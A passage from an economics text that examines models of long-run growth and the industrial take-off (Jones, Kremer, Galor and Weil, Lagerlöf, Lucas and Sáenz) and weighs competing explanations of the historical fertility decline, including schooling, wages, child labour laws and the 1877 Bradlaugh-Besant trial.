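Jones's inferred π falls by more than half, from 0.875% in 1700–1800 to 0.402% in 1800–1900. Britain industrialized in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, so one would expect π to rise around then if better institutions were the cause. The increase that dominates his results comes after 1900, more than a century after machine production began. In his simulation, better institutions in the nineteenth century did not contribute to the classic Industrial Revolution.

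The fall in π may reflect Jones's method more than the period. He chose π to match population, not income, and simulated income is much too low by 1900. In his data, world income per person was $948 in 1875, but the simulation gives $603 in 1900. To reach even the 1875 figure by 1900, the simulated economy would have needed a stock of ideas more than 50% larger and a nineteenth-century π several times higher. Simulated income is still too low in 2000, at $3,116 compared with an estimate of $5,145 for 1992.

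The underestimate of income also affects the forecasts. Because people in the simulation are too poor in 2000, birth rates fall too late. Population growth peaks in 2025, about sixty years after the real peak. World population reaches nearly 26 billion by 2100, about two and a half times the maximum that United Nations demographers expect. Jones noted the late peak in population growth.

He then asked what would have happened if π had stayed at its nineteenth-century value of 0.4% instead of rising to 5%. The same population with the same stock of ideas would find new ideas at only about 15% of the rate. Modern growth would still arrive, but more than 300 years later. He concluded that, for his parameter values, an industrial revolution of some kind was inevitable, but the one that raised living standards in the twentieth century was not.

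The length of the delay depends on the low value for the inventors' share in the nineteenth century. If the true share was several times higher, as the income data suggest, freezing it would have slowed invention less and modern growth would probably have arrived sooner. Still, the delay illustrates how institutions can change the date of a take-off that the scale effect makes inevitable.

The date of a rise in π matters because its effect depends on the size of the population. In the model, doubling π raises the flow of ideas by 68% whatever the population. This makes almost no difference within a lifetime for 3.34 million people who find one idea every few hundred years, but for billions of people it means hundreds of additional ideas each year. Jones suggests that this could explain why earlier periods of progress, such as those in Rome and China, faded out. Better institutions lifted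 incomes for a time, but when they disappeared, population growth on fixed land eroded the gains. However, the model treats the world as a single economy, so testing this explanation would require adding separate regions and the spread of ideas between them.

### What Kremer's regression leaves out

Kremer's estimate of λ = 1.2 rests partly on his finding that population growth was roughly proportional to population. Jones's model implies that this estimate could be too high, because Kremer's regression leaves out π, the innovation share. If π rose along with population, larger populations found more ideas both because they had more people and because they paid inventors a larger share of output, but the regression attributes both effects to population.

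This bias could be large enough to explain the gap between Jones's model and Kremer's data. In a Malthusian economy with σ = 1, the population growth rate for a given π is proportional to population raised to the power λ − (1−φ)(1−β). At Jones's values this power is 0.58, so doubling the population would raise its growth rate by only about 50%, whereas Kremer's data suggest 100%. If π also rose by about 47% with every doubling of population, the power would be 1. In Jones's simulation, π rose by more than this before 1900, roughly doubling with each doubling of population.

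This does not prove that λ is below 1, because Jones assumed λ = 3/4 when he calculated π, and a lower λ requires a larger rise in π. Constant institutions with λ = 1.2 and improving institutions with λ = 3/4 can produce similar population histories, so we cannot tell them apart from population data alone.

λ could also be 1 or more. Kremer cited the economist Simon Kuznets, who argued that larger populations allow more specialization and closer intellectual contact, which make each researcher more productive. Jones chose a lower value because researchers duplicate one another's work. Both effects can occur, since duplication happens when many people work at the same time, while specialization may take generations to develop.

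Modern data show the same bias more clearly, because the research share is at least partly measurable. In his later accounts of American growth, Jones estimates that new ideas have added about 1% a year to income per person since 1950, while the labour force grew by about 1% a year. Someone who ignored changes in the research share would conclude that 1% more researchers eventually raise the stock of ideas by 1%. Jones assumes, based on earlier estimates, that they raise it by a third of 1%. Labour force growth then explains only a third of the contribution of ideas, and the research share must have risen by about 2% a year to explain the rest.

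This share, too, is a residual. Jones has to infer both the strength of the scale effect and the rise in the research share from one number, the growth due to ideas. Official research figures are too incomplete to separate the two, because they mostly cover manufacturing, which employs less than 10% of American workers, and usually leave out the effort of starting a new company. Since the share of effort devoted to invention is hard to measure even today, there is little hope of measuring it directly for 5000 B.C.

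Choosing between the two accounts requires evidence from outside the model, either on what inventors earned or on how population and institutions changed in particular countries. Jones's model also doesn't explain why π rose, and it leaves out education. Parents in the model have fewer children as wages rise only because time spent raising children means giving up more income, and they make no choice about schooling.

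## Galor and Weil's model: education and falling fertility

*Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) added the choice about schooling that Jones's model leaves out. In the model, faster technical change makes schooling more valuable, and better-schooled people speed up technical change. The article was published in its final form in 2000 and became the starting point of unified growth theory.

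### How parents choose

Output in the model is H^β × (A × X)^(1−β), where H is the number of workers times the human capital of each. As in Ashraf and Galor's model, technology A improves only land, X. Each person has a single parent, so one child per adult keeps the population constant.

Adults divide their time between work and children. Raising a child takes a share τ of the parent's time, and educating the child takes a further share e. Parents care about their own consumption and about the total income their children will earn. Under the preferences that Galor and Weil chose, adults who earn comfortably more than subsistence spend a fixed share γ of their time on children, so the number of children per adult is:

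n = γ / (τ + e)

If γ is 30% and τ is 15%, an adult can raise two children without schooling, or one child whose schooling takes another 15%. Poorer adults have less time for children because they must first work long enough to feed themselves. If subsistence costs 80% of what an adult could earn by working full time, only 20% of their time is left for children. Higher wages therefore raise births among the poor. Once adults can feed themselves and still spend 30% of their time on children, higher wages have no effect on births, because parents earn more but also give up more earnings for each hour they spend on children. In Jones's model, higher wages alone eventually reduce births.

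The schooling, e, that parents choose for each child depends on g, the growth of technology between one generation and the next, and not on their income. A child's human capital, h(e, g), rises with schooling and falls with g, because new methods make old knowledge obsolete. Schooling reduces this loss. Galor and Weil took the idea from the economist Theodore Schultz, who argued that when farming methods stay the same for generations, children learn all they need by watching their parents. When methods keep changing, the ability to judge new ones becomes valuable. As evidence, Galor and Weil cite a study of India's Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops from the 1960s. The study found that new technology raised both the return to schooling and school enrolment.

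Parents add schooling until its benefit equals its cost:

h_e / h = 1 / (τ + e)

Here h_e is the gain in human capital from one more unit of schooling. The left side is the percentage gain in the child's skills, and the right side is the percentage rise in the time needed to raise the child. If the left side is smaller even for the first unit of schooling, parents provide none. Faster technical change raises the left side, so there is a threshold growth rate, ĝ, below which nobody goes to school and above which schooling rises with g.

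### How schooling multiplies the effect of population

Technology in the model grows at a rate g(e, L) that increases with the schooling of the working generation and with the size of the population. It is positive even if nobody has any schooling. Galor and Weil left the exact form of this function open. Lagerlöf (2005), in *The Galor-Weil Model Revisited*, published in 2006, chose explicit forms so that he could simulate the model:

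h = (e + ρτ) / (e + ρτ + g)

g = (e + ρτ) × a(L)

The parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much ordinary childcare builds skills compared with schooling. The scale effect, a(L), grows with population up to a limit. With these forms, the threshold growth rate is ĝ = ρ²τ/(1−ρ), and parents start schooling their children once a(L) exceeds ρ/(1−ρ).

If population stays constant long enough for schooling to settle, the equations reduce to two simple rules:

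without schooling: g = ρτ × a(L)

with schooling: g = (1−ρ)τ × a(L)²

Before schooling begins, doubling a(L) doubles the growth rate of technology. Once schooling begins, doubling a(L) quadruples the growth rate, because faster growth also leads parents to educate their children more. The table uses illustrative values (τ = 15%, ρ = 1/2, γ = 30% and generations of 25 years) and assumes that a(L) is still proportional to population.

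| Population (1 = schooling begins) | Parent's time spent schooling each child | Technology growth per year | Growth if nobody had schooling | Children per adult above subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 15% | 2.1% | 0.8% | 1.0 |

The effect of a larger population on technological growth is therefore limited by human capital. In this example, tripling the population would raise the growth of technology from 0.3% to 2.1% a year if parents can educate their children, but only to 0.8% if they cannot.

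### The three regimes

In the Malthusian regime, population is small, technology grows more slowly than the threshold rate ĝ, and children get no schooling. Poverty keeps fertility just above one child per adult, regardless of how many children parents want. Population grows as fast as technology, and income stays constant. But the growing population gradually speeds up technological growth until it exceeds ĝ.

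Schooling then begins, and technology and education speed each other up. Galor and Weil call this stage the post-Malthusian regime. Faster progress now raises births by making parents richer, so they can spend more time on children, but it also lowers births by leading them to spend more of that time on each child. The first effect is stronger while families are still close to subsistence, so population growth rises. European history fits this pattern. Total output in Western Europe grew by about 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1700 and 0.6% a year from 1700 to 1820, and in both periods population growth absorbed two thirds of the increase.

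Once income passes the level at which parents spend their full share γ on children, only the schooling effect remains, so births fall as education rises. In this modern growth regime, income per person grows quickly. In Western Europe, population growth equaled 40% of output growth between 1820 and 1870 and 20% between 1929 and 1990. In England, yearly births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell from 153.6 in the 1870s to 109.0 in the first decade of the twentieth century.

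In the model's middle regime, parents educate children with their own time, which does not count as output, so measured income per person stays at subsistence until the modern regime begins. Galor and Weil acknowledge this simplification in a footnote and argue that income would rise if parents paid teachers instead.

In the general version of Galor and Weil's model, an economy with an intermediate population can sustain either no schooling and slow progress or widespread schooling and fast progress. An economy that starts without schooling stays in the slow outcome until its population grows large enough to remove that outcome. At intermediate population sizes, institutions could bring the take-off forward without any additional people if they gave education a large enough push. Galor and Weil did not pursue this possibility, though they note that public schooling would change the model's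 dynamics.

### Does growth still need more people?

In Galor and Weil's model, the scale effect of population starts the take-off. Without it, technology growth would never cross the threshold, and the economy would stay Malthusian. Because of this effect, Galor considers the transition an inevitable by-product of development. After the take-off, growth no longer requires a rising population. If population is constant, schooling and the growth rate of technology are constant too, and income per person rises forever.

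In a semi-endogenous model, by contrast, growth fades if the number of researchers stays constant, however well educated they are. Growth doesn't fade this way in Galor and Weil's model because population and schooling determine the percentage growth rate of technology, which amounts to setting the spillover parameter φ to 1. If φ is below 1, as the American research data suggest, education raises the level of income but can't sustain its growth.

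Galor and Weil considered this alternative, which Jones had proposed in 1995. In their model, it leads to a stable steady state in which population and technology both grow at constant rates. If population growth slows, so does technological progress, which makes schooling less valuable and leads parents to have more children. Growth would then require an ever-larger population, but parents would have enough children to provide it.

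If a(L) rose with population without limit, every doubling of an already educated population would quadruple the growth rate, and growth would explode unless births fell to replacement. Lagerlöf therefore set a(L) = min(θL, a*), so that a(L) rises in proportion to population until population reaches a*/θ, after which additional people have no effect on the growth rate. Growth then settles at (1−ρ)τ × a*² per generation, whether or not population keeps rising.

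The cap, a*, has to be high enough for the take-off to happen before the scale effect reaches it. In Lagerlöf's equations, schooling begins when population reaches ρ/(θ(1−ρ)). If a* were below ρ/(1−ρ), no population would be large enough to start it. Without the scale effect, a(L) would be constant and there would be no transition, because parents would either never school their children or have done so from the beginning.

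Institutions could affect the timing of the take-off by changing θ, which measures how much each person adds to progress. Halving θ doubles the population at which schooling begins and halves the growth rate of a Malthusian population, so the wait for the take-off more than doubles. As in Kremer's and Jones's models, a less inventive society of the same size can industrialize much later, even if the take-off is inevitable.

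In one variant of Galor and Weil's model, the take-off does not depend on population. The return to schooling rises with the level of technology instead of its growth rate, so technology would eventually become advanced enough to make schooling worthwhile even if the population stayed constant. They rejected this variant because it implies that technology has favoured skilled workers throughout history. They point out that parts of the Industrial Revolution raised the demand for unskilled workers.

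### Take-offs without a scale effect

In two later models, the economy takes off without population affecting technology, but each model has to assume the technical progress that starts the take-off. *The empirics of economic growth over time and across nations* (Cervellati, Meyerheim and Sunde, 2022) divides the economy into two sectors, one using land and unskilled labour and the other using physical capital and skilled labour. Young adults work in the unskilled sector and decide how much to save, how many children to have and how much education to get for themselves. When they are older, they work in the skilled sector.

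The model takes productivity growth as given, at 29% per 20-year generation in the unskilled sector and 19% in the skilled one. As productivity and savings grow, the skilled wage rises. Once it passes a threshold, people pay for education and have fewer children. More skilled workers make machines more profitable, and more machines raise the skilled wage, so people invest in education and machines at the same time.

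This process alone could not reproduce the speed-up in English growth, so Cervellati and colleagues assumed that education also makes productivity grow faster. Part of this effect depends on the level of education and is permanent, while the rest depends on how quickly education is rising and disappears once it stops. At their parameter values, young adults eventually spend up to a third of their income on education. Income growth peaks at 2.25% a year while education is expanding, then slows to 1% in the long run, even though population no longer grows. Without education's effect on productivity, long-run growth would be about 0.4%.

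*The Global Industrial Revolution* (Lucas and Sáenz, 2025) adds women's work to the account. In their model, each household has two parents, who can farm with land and unskilled labour or use a modern technology whose output is proportional to human capital. They assume, based on earlier estimates, that an hour of the mother's time builds 56% more skill in a child than an hour of the father's. Fathers are better at heavy physical work, an advantage that matters in early industry and disappears as human capital grows. Mothers therefore work less for a time as they invest in their children, and return to work when families shrink and their own skills are worth more. This reproduces the U-shaped pattern of women's employment, which is high in poor countries, lower in middle-income countries and higher again in rich ones.

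The take-off begins in farming, where Lucas and Sáenz assume that productivity starts to grow by 0.65% a year in 1640. Population growth doesn't affect technology in either sector. It only leaves each family with less land. Parents start investing in their children's skills once income is about 13% above its old level. If they never did, income would stop rising once population growth offset the gains in farm productivity, at (1.473)^2.5, or about 2.6, times its old level. The figure 1.473 is the growth in farm productivity over 60 years, and the exponent is 1 divided by land's share of 0.4. By the same formula, if farm productivity grew by less than about 0.08% a year, income would never rise by 13% and the economy would stay poor. Lucas and Sáenz therefore say that the escape from stagnation is not inevitable.

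Later growth depends on the strong assumption that each generation's human capital is the previous generation's multiplied by a factor that depends on parents' time. The same hours of parenting therefore add more skill in each generation, in proportion to what the parents already have, and income grows by 1.9% a year forever. Jones sees essentially no evidence for this kind of learning.

| Model | What starts the take-off | Effect of population on technology | Growth with constant population |
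|---|---|---|---|
| Galor and Weil | Population raises technology growth above the schooling threshold | Larger population, faster growth | Continues |
| Lagerlöf | The same | Larger population, faster growth, up to a cap | Continues |
| Cervellati and colleagues | Assumed productivity growth raises skilled wages | None | Continues at 1% a year |
| Lucas and Sáenz | Assumed growth in farm productivity from 1640 | None | Continues at 1.9% a year |

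The later models show that an economy can take off without a scale effect if something else raises productivity first. They don't explain why productivity began to grow when it did, which the scale effect is meant to explain.

### How well the models fit

Lagerlöf took his parameter values from related models and from data. He reports that the model reproduces the broad pattern in Western Europe, where population growth rose and then fell while technology sped up. The model also produces population cycles before the take-off, which Galor and Weil had not emphasized. When population is large, income is close to subsistence and parents can hardly afford children. The next generation is then small and rich, so it has many children, and the cycle repeats.

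The cycles disappear as growth takes hold. In the Malthusian period, they persist even if adults live longer, but they stop if each child takes enough of a parent's time. If land earns a third of output, a child would have to take more than a quarter of that time, which Lagerlöf considers perhaps unrealistic. He notes that European population growth fluctuated far more before industrialization, although he does not claim that the model explains the Black Death.

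The other two models fit Britain's income well, but mostly because their makers chose the parameters to produce that fit. Cervellati and colleagues matched the start of the fertility decline in England (1880), the peak growth rate and the long-run growth rate. Lucas and Sáenz matched British income between 1400 and 2000, using 60-year periods. A better test is how well the models fit data that wasn't used to set the parameters.

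Lucas and Sáenz's model fits such data only partly. Fertility rises until about 1820 and then falls, as it did in Britain, but it drops below replacement about 60 years too early. The modern technology appears in 1880, about 60 years too late. The model's largest error is that it keeps all workers in traditional farming until 1820, when less than 40% of British workers were in agriculture. Even in the fifteenth century the share was below 60%. Much of Britain's workforce had therefore left farming before parents in the model make the investments that are supposed to cause the move.

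### Did schooling come too late?

The main objection to these models is that schooling in England rose too late to have caused the first factories. Historians often date the start of the Industrial Revolution to around 1770. According to figures that Galor and Weil cite, people born in England and Wales between 1801 and 1805 had an average of 2.3 years of schooling. The average was 5.2 years for those born between 1852 and 1856, and 9.1 years for those born between 1897 and 1906. Cervellati and colleagues date England's take-off in education to between 1880 and 1900.

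Galor replies that the objection applies to only one part of the process. In his account, technology and population together drove the first phase of industrialization, and human capital became important in the second. Industry's growing demand for skills then led parents to have fewer children, so that progress raised income instead of population. This fits the data on births, which peaked in England and Wales in 1871. It also fits Galor and Weil's view that parts of the early Industrial Revolution favoured unskilled workers.

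The reply is convincing for the period after 1870, but it means education explains less of the acceleration in growth. If schooling did not contribute to the first century of industrialization, the scale effect alone has to explain the early acceleration, as in Kremer's model. In the illustrative table above, population without schooling raises technology growth only in proportion to its size. Any faster increase before 1870 would need another cause, such as better institutions.

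Another difficulty is that schooling more than doubled between the groups born in the early 1800s and the 1850s, while fertility was still rising. Galor and Weil's model allows this only if most families were still close enough to subsistence for higher income to increase births. It is doubtful that English parents in the 1860s were that poor, since by Galor's figures average income in Western Europe was already $1,204 in 1820, nearly three times the African level of $418. Economists have also proposed other causes for the fertility decline, including lower child mortality and higher wages for women.

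Lucas and Sáenz's model suggests a different reply, that schooling figures miss most of the skills children acquired. All education in their model takes place at home, and human capital rises twelvefold by 1880 and a further eightfold by 2000. The later rise compares with a roughly tenfold increase in an index based on years of schooling and a more than fourfold increase in a broader index of human capital. These indices begin only in 1870, however, so they don't cover the twelvefold rise that supposedly caused the take-off, and Lucas and Sáenz know of no comparable figures for pre-industrial Britain. Parents may well have taught their children more as technology changed, but the model is so far the only source for how much.

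## Why fertility fell: the competing explanations

Galor and Weil attribute the fall in births to growing demand for education, but in England schooling rose for decades before births began to fall. Economists have therefore proposed other causes: higher wages that made parents' time more expensive, falling child mortality, better pay for women, laws on child labour and schooling, and changes in what couples believed or knew about limiting births. The choice among these causes affects how much of modern living standards one credits to population and how much to institutions, because the fall in births ended one of the two effects that reinforced each other in Kremer's model. A larger population still found more ideas, but the additional output no longer produced a larger population.

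### How much of the feedback had to disappear

Let r be the percentage rise in population that follows a 1% rise in technology. The exponent k in the growth equation derived from Kremer's model, which is positive if growth accelerates, then becomes:

k = λ × r − (1 − φ)

In a Malthusian economy where land earns a third of output, each 1% rise in technology raises population by about 3%, so r is 3. With Kremer's estimates of λ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4, k is also 3. If population stops responding to technology, r is zero and k is −0.6, so every doubling of technology cuts its growth rate by about a third. At these values of λ and φ, growth accelerates when r is above 0.5, so it would still have accelerated if r had fallen from 3 to 1. With the American research data (λ = 1, φ = −2), k is zero even when r is 3, so any weakening of the population response makes growth slow down.

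The fall in births also made income per person grow faster, because population growth absorbed far less of the increase in output. For the same growth of output, income per person in Western Europe rose 2.4 times as fast between 1929 and 1990 as before 1820.

If technology caused births to fall, growth would eventually have stopped accelerating in every economy that grew through Kremer's feedback, and nobody should have extrapolated the curve to infinity. If laws or beliefs caused the fall, the acceleration could have ended much earlier or later than it did.

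### Rising demand for education

In Galor and Weil's explanation, faster technical change leads to more schooling, and more schooling leads to fewer births. The best historical evidence concerns the second step.

Becker, Cinnirella and Woessmann (2010), in *The Trade-off between Fertility and Education*, studied 334 Prussian counties in 1849, decades before Prussian births began their lasting decline. Counties with higher school enrolment had fewer children per woman, but this might be because smaller families could afford more schooling. To isolate the effect of schooling, they used two influences on enrolment that they assumed did not directly affect births: inequality in land ownership, and distance from Wittenberg, where Martin Luther taught, because Protestants promoted reading. They found that causation ran in both directions and that rising enrolment lowered fertility by about 20%.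 Counties with more schooling in 1849 also had larger falls in fertility between 1880 and 1905.

This is good evidence that schooling reduced births. It does not show that technical change increased schooling, because the differences in enrolment came from religion and land ownership. Families in a Prussian county could have been small for reasons unrelated to the number of inventors in the world.

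Modern data give weaker support. Countries with more education, higher income or lower mortality tend to have lower fertility. But in *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition*, Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi (2026) found that within countries over the past 60 years, larger falls in fertility were only weakly associated with larger improvements in any of the three.

Competition for status, as well as technology, may lead parents to want more education for their children. In *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea*, Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2024) model parents who want their children to be better educated than other people's children. They estimate that Korean fertility would be 28% higher without this rivalry. As in Galor and Weil's model, parents who want more schooling for each child have fewer children.

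If technology did create the demand for education, the fall in births was a delayed effect of scale, and Kremer's acceleration was always temporary. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete because it mainly concerns the effect of schooling on births.

### Higher wages and the cost of parents' time

In Jones's model, births eventually fall because higher wages increase the income parents give up when they spend time raising children. Better technology eventually raises wages, so the decline follows almost automatically, but this result depends on the preferences Jones chose for parents.

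Galor rejects this explanation, partly because of evidence from within France and England. He cites a study of France between 1876 and 1896, when births there were falling, in which higher income per person raised fertility after adjusting for education, mortality and the gap in literacy between men and women.

*Accounting for Fertility Decline During the Transition to Growth* (Doepke 2004) provides a second test by comparing South Korea and Brazil. Income in the two countries grew at similar rates from the 1950s to the 1980s, and women in both had an average of six children in 1960. Fertility then fell much faster in Korea. Through most of the transition, Brazilian women had over two more children than Korean women at the same level of income, a gap too large for wages alone to explain.

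Other prices could also make children more expensive as technology improves. In Ho's *Industrious Selection* (2016), a growing population speeds up technical progress, and the shift towards manufacturing eventually makes food, and therefore children, more expensive relative to other goods. Like Jones's mechanism, this would make the fertility decline a result of scale. Ho simulates Britain but does not test this explanation against the alternatives.

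### Falling child mortality

Parents who want a certain number of children to reach adulthood need fewer births when fewer children die. Galor notes that child mortality fell before fertility in most advanced economies, which fits this explanation, though France is one exception.

The fall in child mortality does not match the size of the fall in fertility. Doepke reports that 27% of English children died before the age of five in 1861 and 19% in 1911. To have the same number of surviving children, parents would have needed about 10% fewer births, but births per 1,000 women fell by 29% between the 1870s and the first decade of the twentieth century. Between 1960 and 1980, deaths before the age of five fell from 12% to 3% in Korea and from 18% to 8% in Brazil. By the same calculation, births should have fallen by about 9% in Korea and 11% in Brazil, but they fell much faster in Korea.

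Falling mortality is an even weaker explanation for the end of Kremer's feedback, which depends on how many people grow up. If parents replace lost children one for one, lower mortality reduces births but leaves the next generation the same size. In Doepke's model, lower child mortality reduces births but increases the number of surviving children, so population grows faster.

Parents might also have had extra children in case some died, and stopped doing so once survival became more certain. According to Doepke, however, mortality has only a minor effect on fertility in such models if parents care about their children's welfare and can decide on each birth after seeing whether earlier children survive.

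### Women's relative wages

Higher pay for fathers mainly raises a family's income, but higher pay for mothers also raises the cost of a child if mothers do most of the childcare. Suppose a couple spends 15% of what both could earn by working full time on children, and each child takes 15% of the mother's time. The number of children is then:

n = (father's wage + mother's wage) / mother's wage

If the woman's wage is half the man's, the couple has three children. At three quarters of his wage they have 2.3, and at equal pay they have two. Doubling both wages doesn't change the number of children, so only the ratio matters in this example.

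Some evidence comes from the Rosenwald schools, which a philanthropic programme built for black children in the rural American South in the early twentieth century. Rural black women who had access to these schools as children were more likely to have better-paid work by ages 18 to 22. They were also less likely to have children, and those who did were less likely to have large families. This fits the explanation, although schooling may have changed their knowledge and ambitions as well as their wages.

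Women's legal rights may have had a similar effect. Hazan, Weiss and Zoabi (2022), in *Women's Liberation and the Demographic Transition*, estimated that giving women economic rights in the United States in the late nineteenth century lowered fertility by about 0.2 children per woman, or 7%.

Women's relative pay can rise because machines replace physical strength, which would make the fall in births a result of technology. It can also rise because laws let women own property, keep their earnings or enter more occupations. In the American estimate, the law had an effect, but it was far too small to account for the whole transition.

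### Child labour and schooling laws

Working children pay for part of their own upbringing, so a ban on child labour makes a large family more expensive. Free schooling makes educated children cheaper. Doepke built a model to compare the two policies.

In Doepke's model, people first produce everything by farming a fixed amount of land. Industry needs no land, and people start using it once it is productive enough. Parents send either all their children to school or all of them to work. Doepke set the parameters to match the modern United States and pre-industrial England. Each child takes 15.5% of one adult's time, a working child earns 7% of an unskilled adult's wage, and teaching a child takes 4% of a skilled adult's time.

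The table shows why the ban has the larger effect. It gives the cost of a child to an unskilled parent as a share of that parent's full-time wage. It assumes that skilled workers earn twice as much as unskilled ones, and it ignores taxes and the small cost of goods for each child.

| Policy | Child without schooling | Child with schooling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 8.5% | 23.5% | 2.8 |
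| State pays half the cost of schooling | 8.5% | 19.5% | 2.3 |
| Ban on child labour | 15.5% | 23.5% | 1.5 |
| Both | 15.5% | 19.5% | 1.3 |

A ban on child labor nearly doubles the cost of a child without schooling. A school subsidy lowers the cost of educated children, so parents who would have paid for school anyway have more of them. In Doepke's simulations, a subsidy alone raised fertility at first, while a ban alone had almost the same effect on fertility as both policies together.

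In *Fertility in sub-Saharan Africa*, Collins, Guarnieri and Rainer (2025) tested the weaker policy, free primary education, and found that it lowered fertility by about 0.1 children per woman, or 4%. The effect should be small if the benefits of more schooling and the lower cost of educated children partly offset each other.

Doepke then simulated three histories. Without any reform, a rough version of Brazil's history, fertility fell slowly from a peak below five children per woman to about three. With both policies in place at the start of industrialization, as in Korea, fertility reached replacement level in less than two generations. The largest gap between these two simulations was about 1.5 children, or 60% of the largest gap in the actual data. When the policies came 75 years later, as in England, fertility fell a little at first and then quickly after the reforms.

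The English dates support this account only partly. Parliament first restricted child labour in factories in 1833, with little effect. It put primary education under public control in 1870, made it compulsory in 1880 and largely free in 1891. The share of children aged 10 to 14 who worked fell from 26% in 1871 to 20% in 1881 and 14% in 1911. But the birth rate began to fall sharply in 1877, before school became compulsory.

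*The effect of compulsory schooling laws and child labor restrictions on fertility* uses changes that US states made to these laws at different times in the early twentieth century. Parents had fewer children where laws limited the work their children could do. This is better evidence for the effect of policy than a comparison of Brazil and Korea, which also differed in land ownership and much else.

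Technology may have led to the laws. Doepke treats them as given, but he mentions two theories in which growing demand for skilled workers produces them. In one, employers gain from a better-educated workforce. In the other, parents who already send their children to school no longer need the income from child labour and so support a ban. If either theory is right, part of the laws' effect on births came from technology.

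Policy could still change the start and length of the decline by decades, which is enough to affect population size. It cannot change the growth rate of technology in Doepke's model, because he assumes that productivity in farming and industry grows at fixed rates. A Kremer-style forecast would therefore need an assumption about when governments restrict child labour, and that assumption cannot be derived from the historical relationship between population and growth.

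### The trial of 1877

In 1877, birth rates began to fall in towns and the countryside across all regions of England and Wales. Slow changes in wages or schooling cannot easily explain such a sudden fall. *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition* (Beach and Hanlon 2021, final version 2023) attributes it to a change in what couples considered moral.

That year the activists Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant stood trial in London for publishing a book by the American doctor Charles Knowlton. The book defended the right of married couples to choose the size of their families and described simple methods of contraception. Bradlaugh and Besant had invited arrest to gain publicity. British newspapers had hardly mentioned the subject before, but in 1877 they published nearly 1,200 articles that named one or both defendants. A jury convicted them, but a court overturned the verdict in 1878.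 Besant's own book on family planning had sold 175,000 copies by 1891.

To test whether economic conditions could explain the fall in fertility, Beach and Hanlon compared groups that lived in the same places under the same laws. If births fell among people of British origin but not among their neighbours, neither local wages nor local laws could easily be the cause.

| Place | Comparison | Change after 1877 (births per 1,000 women a year) |
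|---|---|---|
| Canadian counties | Entirely British-origin county against entirely French-origin county | −17.9 (13%) |
| Canada, women in the same county | British-origin women against other women | −5.2 (4%) |
| United States | Married women with British parents against married women with other European parents | −2.5 to −3.1 |
| England and Wales, 98 districts | Each newspaper that opened just before the trial, against districts where one opened just after | −2.7 |

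The Canadian results are the most convincing. Before 1877, fertility in mostly English-speaking Ontario was at least as high as in mostly French-speaking Quebec, and trends did not differ significantly between English- and French-speaking counties. The difference between English and French speakers within counties remained after adjusting for age and occupation. It is smaller than the difference between counties partly because the data miss children who lived apart from their mothers, and perhaps also because French speakers copied the new behaviour of their English-speaking neighbours. Evidence from South Africa points in the same direction, but the results depend on the weight given to the most populated districts.

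These comparisons show that something specific to people with British ties changed around 1877, and the newspaper test connects this change to the trial. Birth rates in districts with early and late newspaper openings had followed similar trends, then fell further where a local paper had opened in time to report the trial. The estimated effect equals only about 6% of the total fall in English births between the 1870s and the first decade of the twentieth century, and by 1883–1887 the difference between districts had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. However, the estimate covers only the effect of one additional paper. People in every district could hear about the trial from older papers, so its full effect may have been much larger, but this test cannot measure it.

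The trial probably did not change births through better contraception, since the main methods stayed the same. Access alone also seems to have little effect. In a recent experiment in Burkina Faso, giving women free contraception hardly changed the number of births (Dupas, Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Rossi, 2025, *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility*). Contraception may reduce births only once couples want smaller families and consider it acceptable to limit them.

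### France and the spread of smaller families

France is the hardest case for explanations based on industrial technology. French births began to fall in the eighteenth century, before France industrialized and about a century before births fell in England. In *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France* (2023), Guillaume Blanc traced the decline using family trees that volunteers compiled online. Fertility fell earlier where the Catholic Church had lost influence. To separate religion from local conditions, he compared people before and after secularization, as well as migrants' children, who lived in one place but had parents from another. He estimated that secularization reduced fertility by about one child per woman.

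Beach and Hanlon also cite a study by Blanc and Romain Wacziarg of one French village over more than 150 years. The study provided little evidence that births fell after changes in economic incentives.

Inheritance law may also have lowered fertility. In *Revolutionary Transition*, Gay, Gobbi and Goñi (2025) found that the French Revolution's reforms, which required parents to divide property among their children, lowered fertility by about half a child. Under these rules, a large family meant dividing a farm into many small plots. Births had started to fall before the reforms, so inheritance law can explain why the decline went further but not why it began.

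*Fertility and Modernity* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2022) examines how the fertility decline spread through Europe between 1830 and 1970. They measured cultural distance from France by how closely each region's language was related to French. Regions closer to France by this measure began to limit births earlier. Education, urban life and low infant mortality were associated with lower fertility at any given time, but cultural distance better explained when the decline started. Regions with similar languages may also have traded more and shared other institutions, so the measure may capture more than the spread of beliefs.

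Evidence from France and Canada limits how much of the fertility decline technology can explain. In France, births fell without factories or mass schooling, so the decline could begin without industrial technology. In Quebec, French-speaking women kept having large families after 1877, while English-speaking women in the same counties, with the same economy and laws, began to have fewer children. The economic conditions that accompanied industrial technology were therefore not enough to start the decline everywhere at once.

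### Whether the feedback had to end

Economic and cultural explanations can both be right. Gobbi and colleagues propose a model in which customs about marriage and inheritance, together with beliefs and health, limit how far families can respond to economic incentives. Suppose rising costs mean couples would now choose to have only three children, but custom makes it unacceptable to have fewer than five. Couples will keep having five, however strong the incentive to have fewer becomes, until the custom changes. Births per couple can then fall to three within a few years.

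Beach and Hanlon suspect that something similar happened in Britain. In their account, the growing importance of education had given couples a reason to have fewer children, but Victorian morality stopped them from acting on it until the trial. How far births then fell depended on economic change.

Every country that is now industrialized has gone through a fertility decline, which is one argument that the decline was inevitable. But if smaller families spread from France, the European declines are not independent cases, and their number is weak evidence that births would have fallen without the French example. Technology still probably made a decline more likely over time, because it raised the return to education and reduced the value of child labour. There is only weak evidence that births must fall at an exact date or at a particular level of population or income.

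Under hyperbolic growth, a few decades make a large difference to population. On Kremer's regression line, population takes 38 years to grow from 2.5 to 5 billion and another 19 to reach 10 billion. The first doubling actually took 37 years, from 1950 to 1987. At the line's pace, the second would have ended around 2006, but population is still below 10 billion. If births in the most populous countries had fallen a generation later, the world would have had far more potential inventors, and far more people to feed, by the end of the twentieth century.

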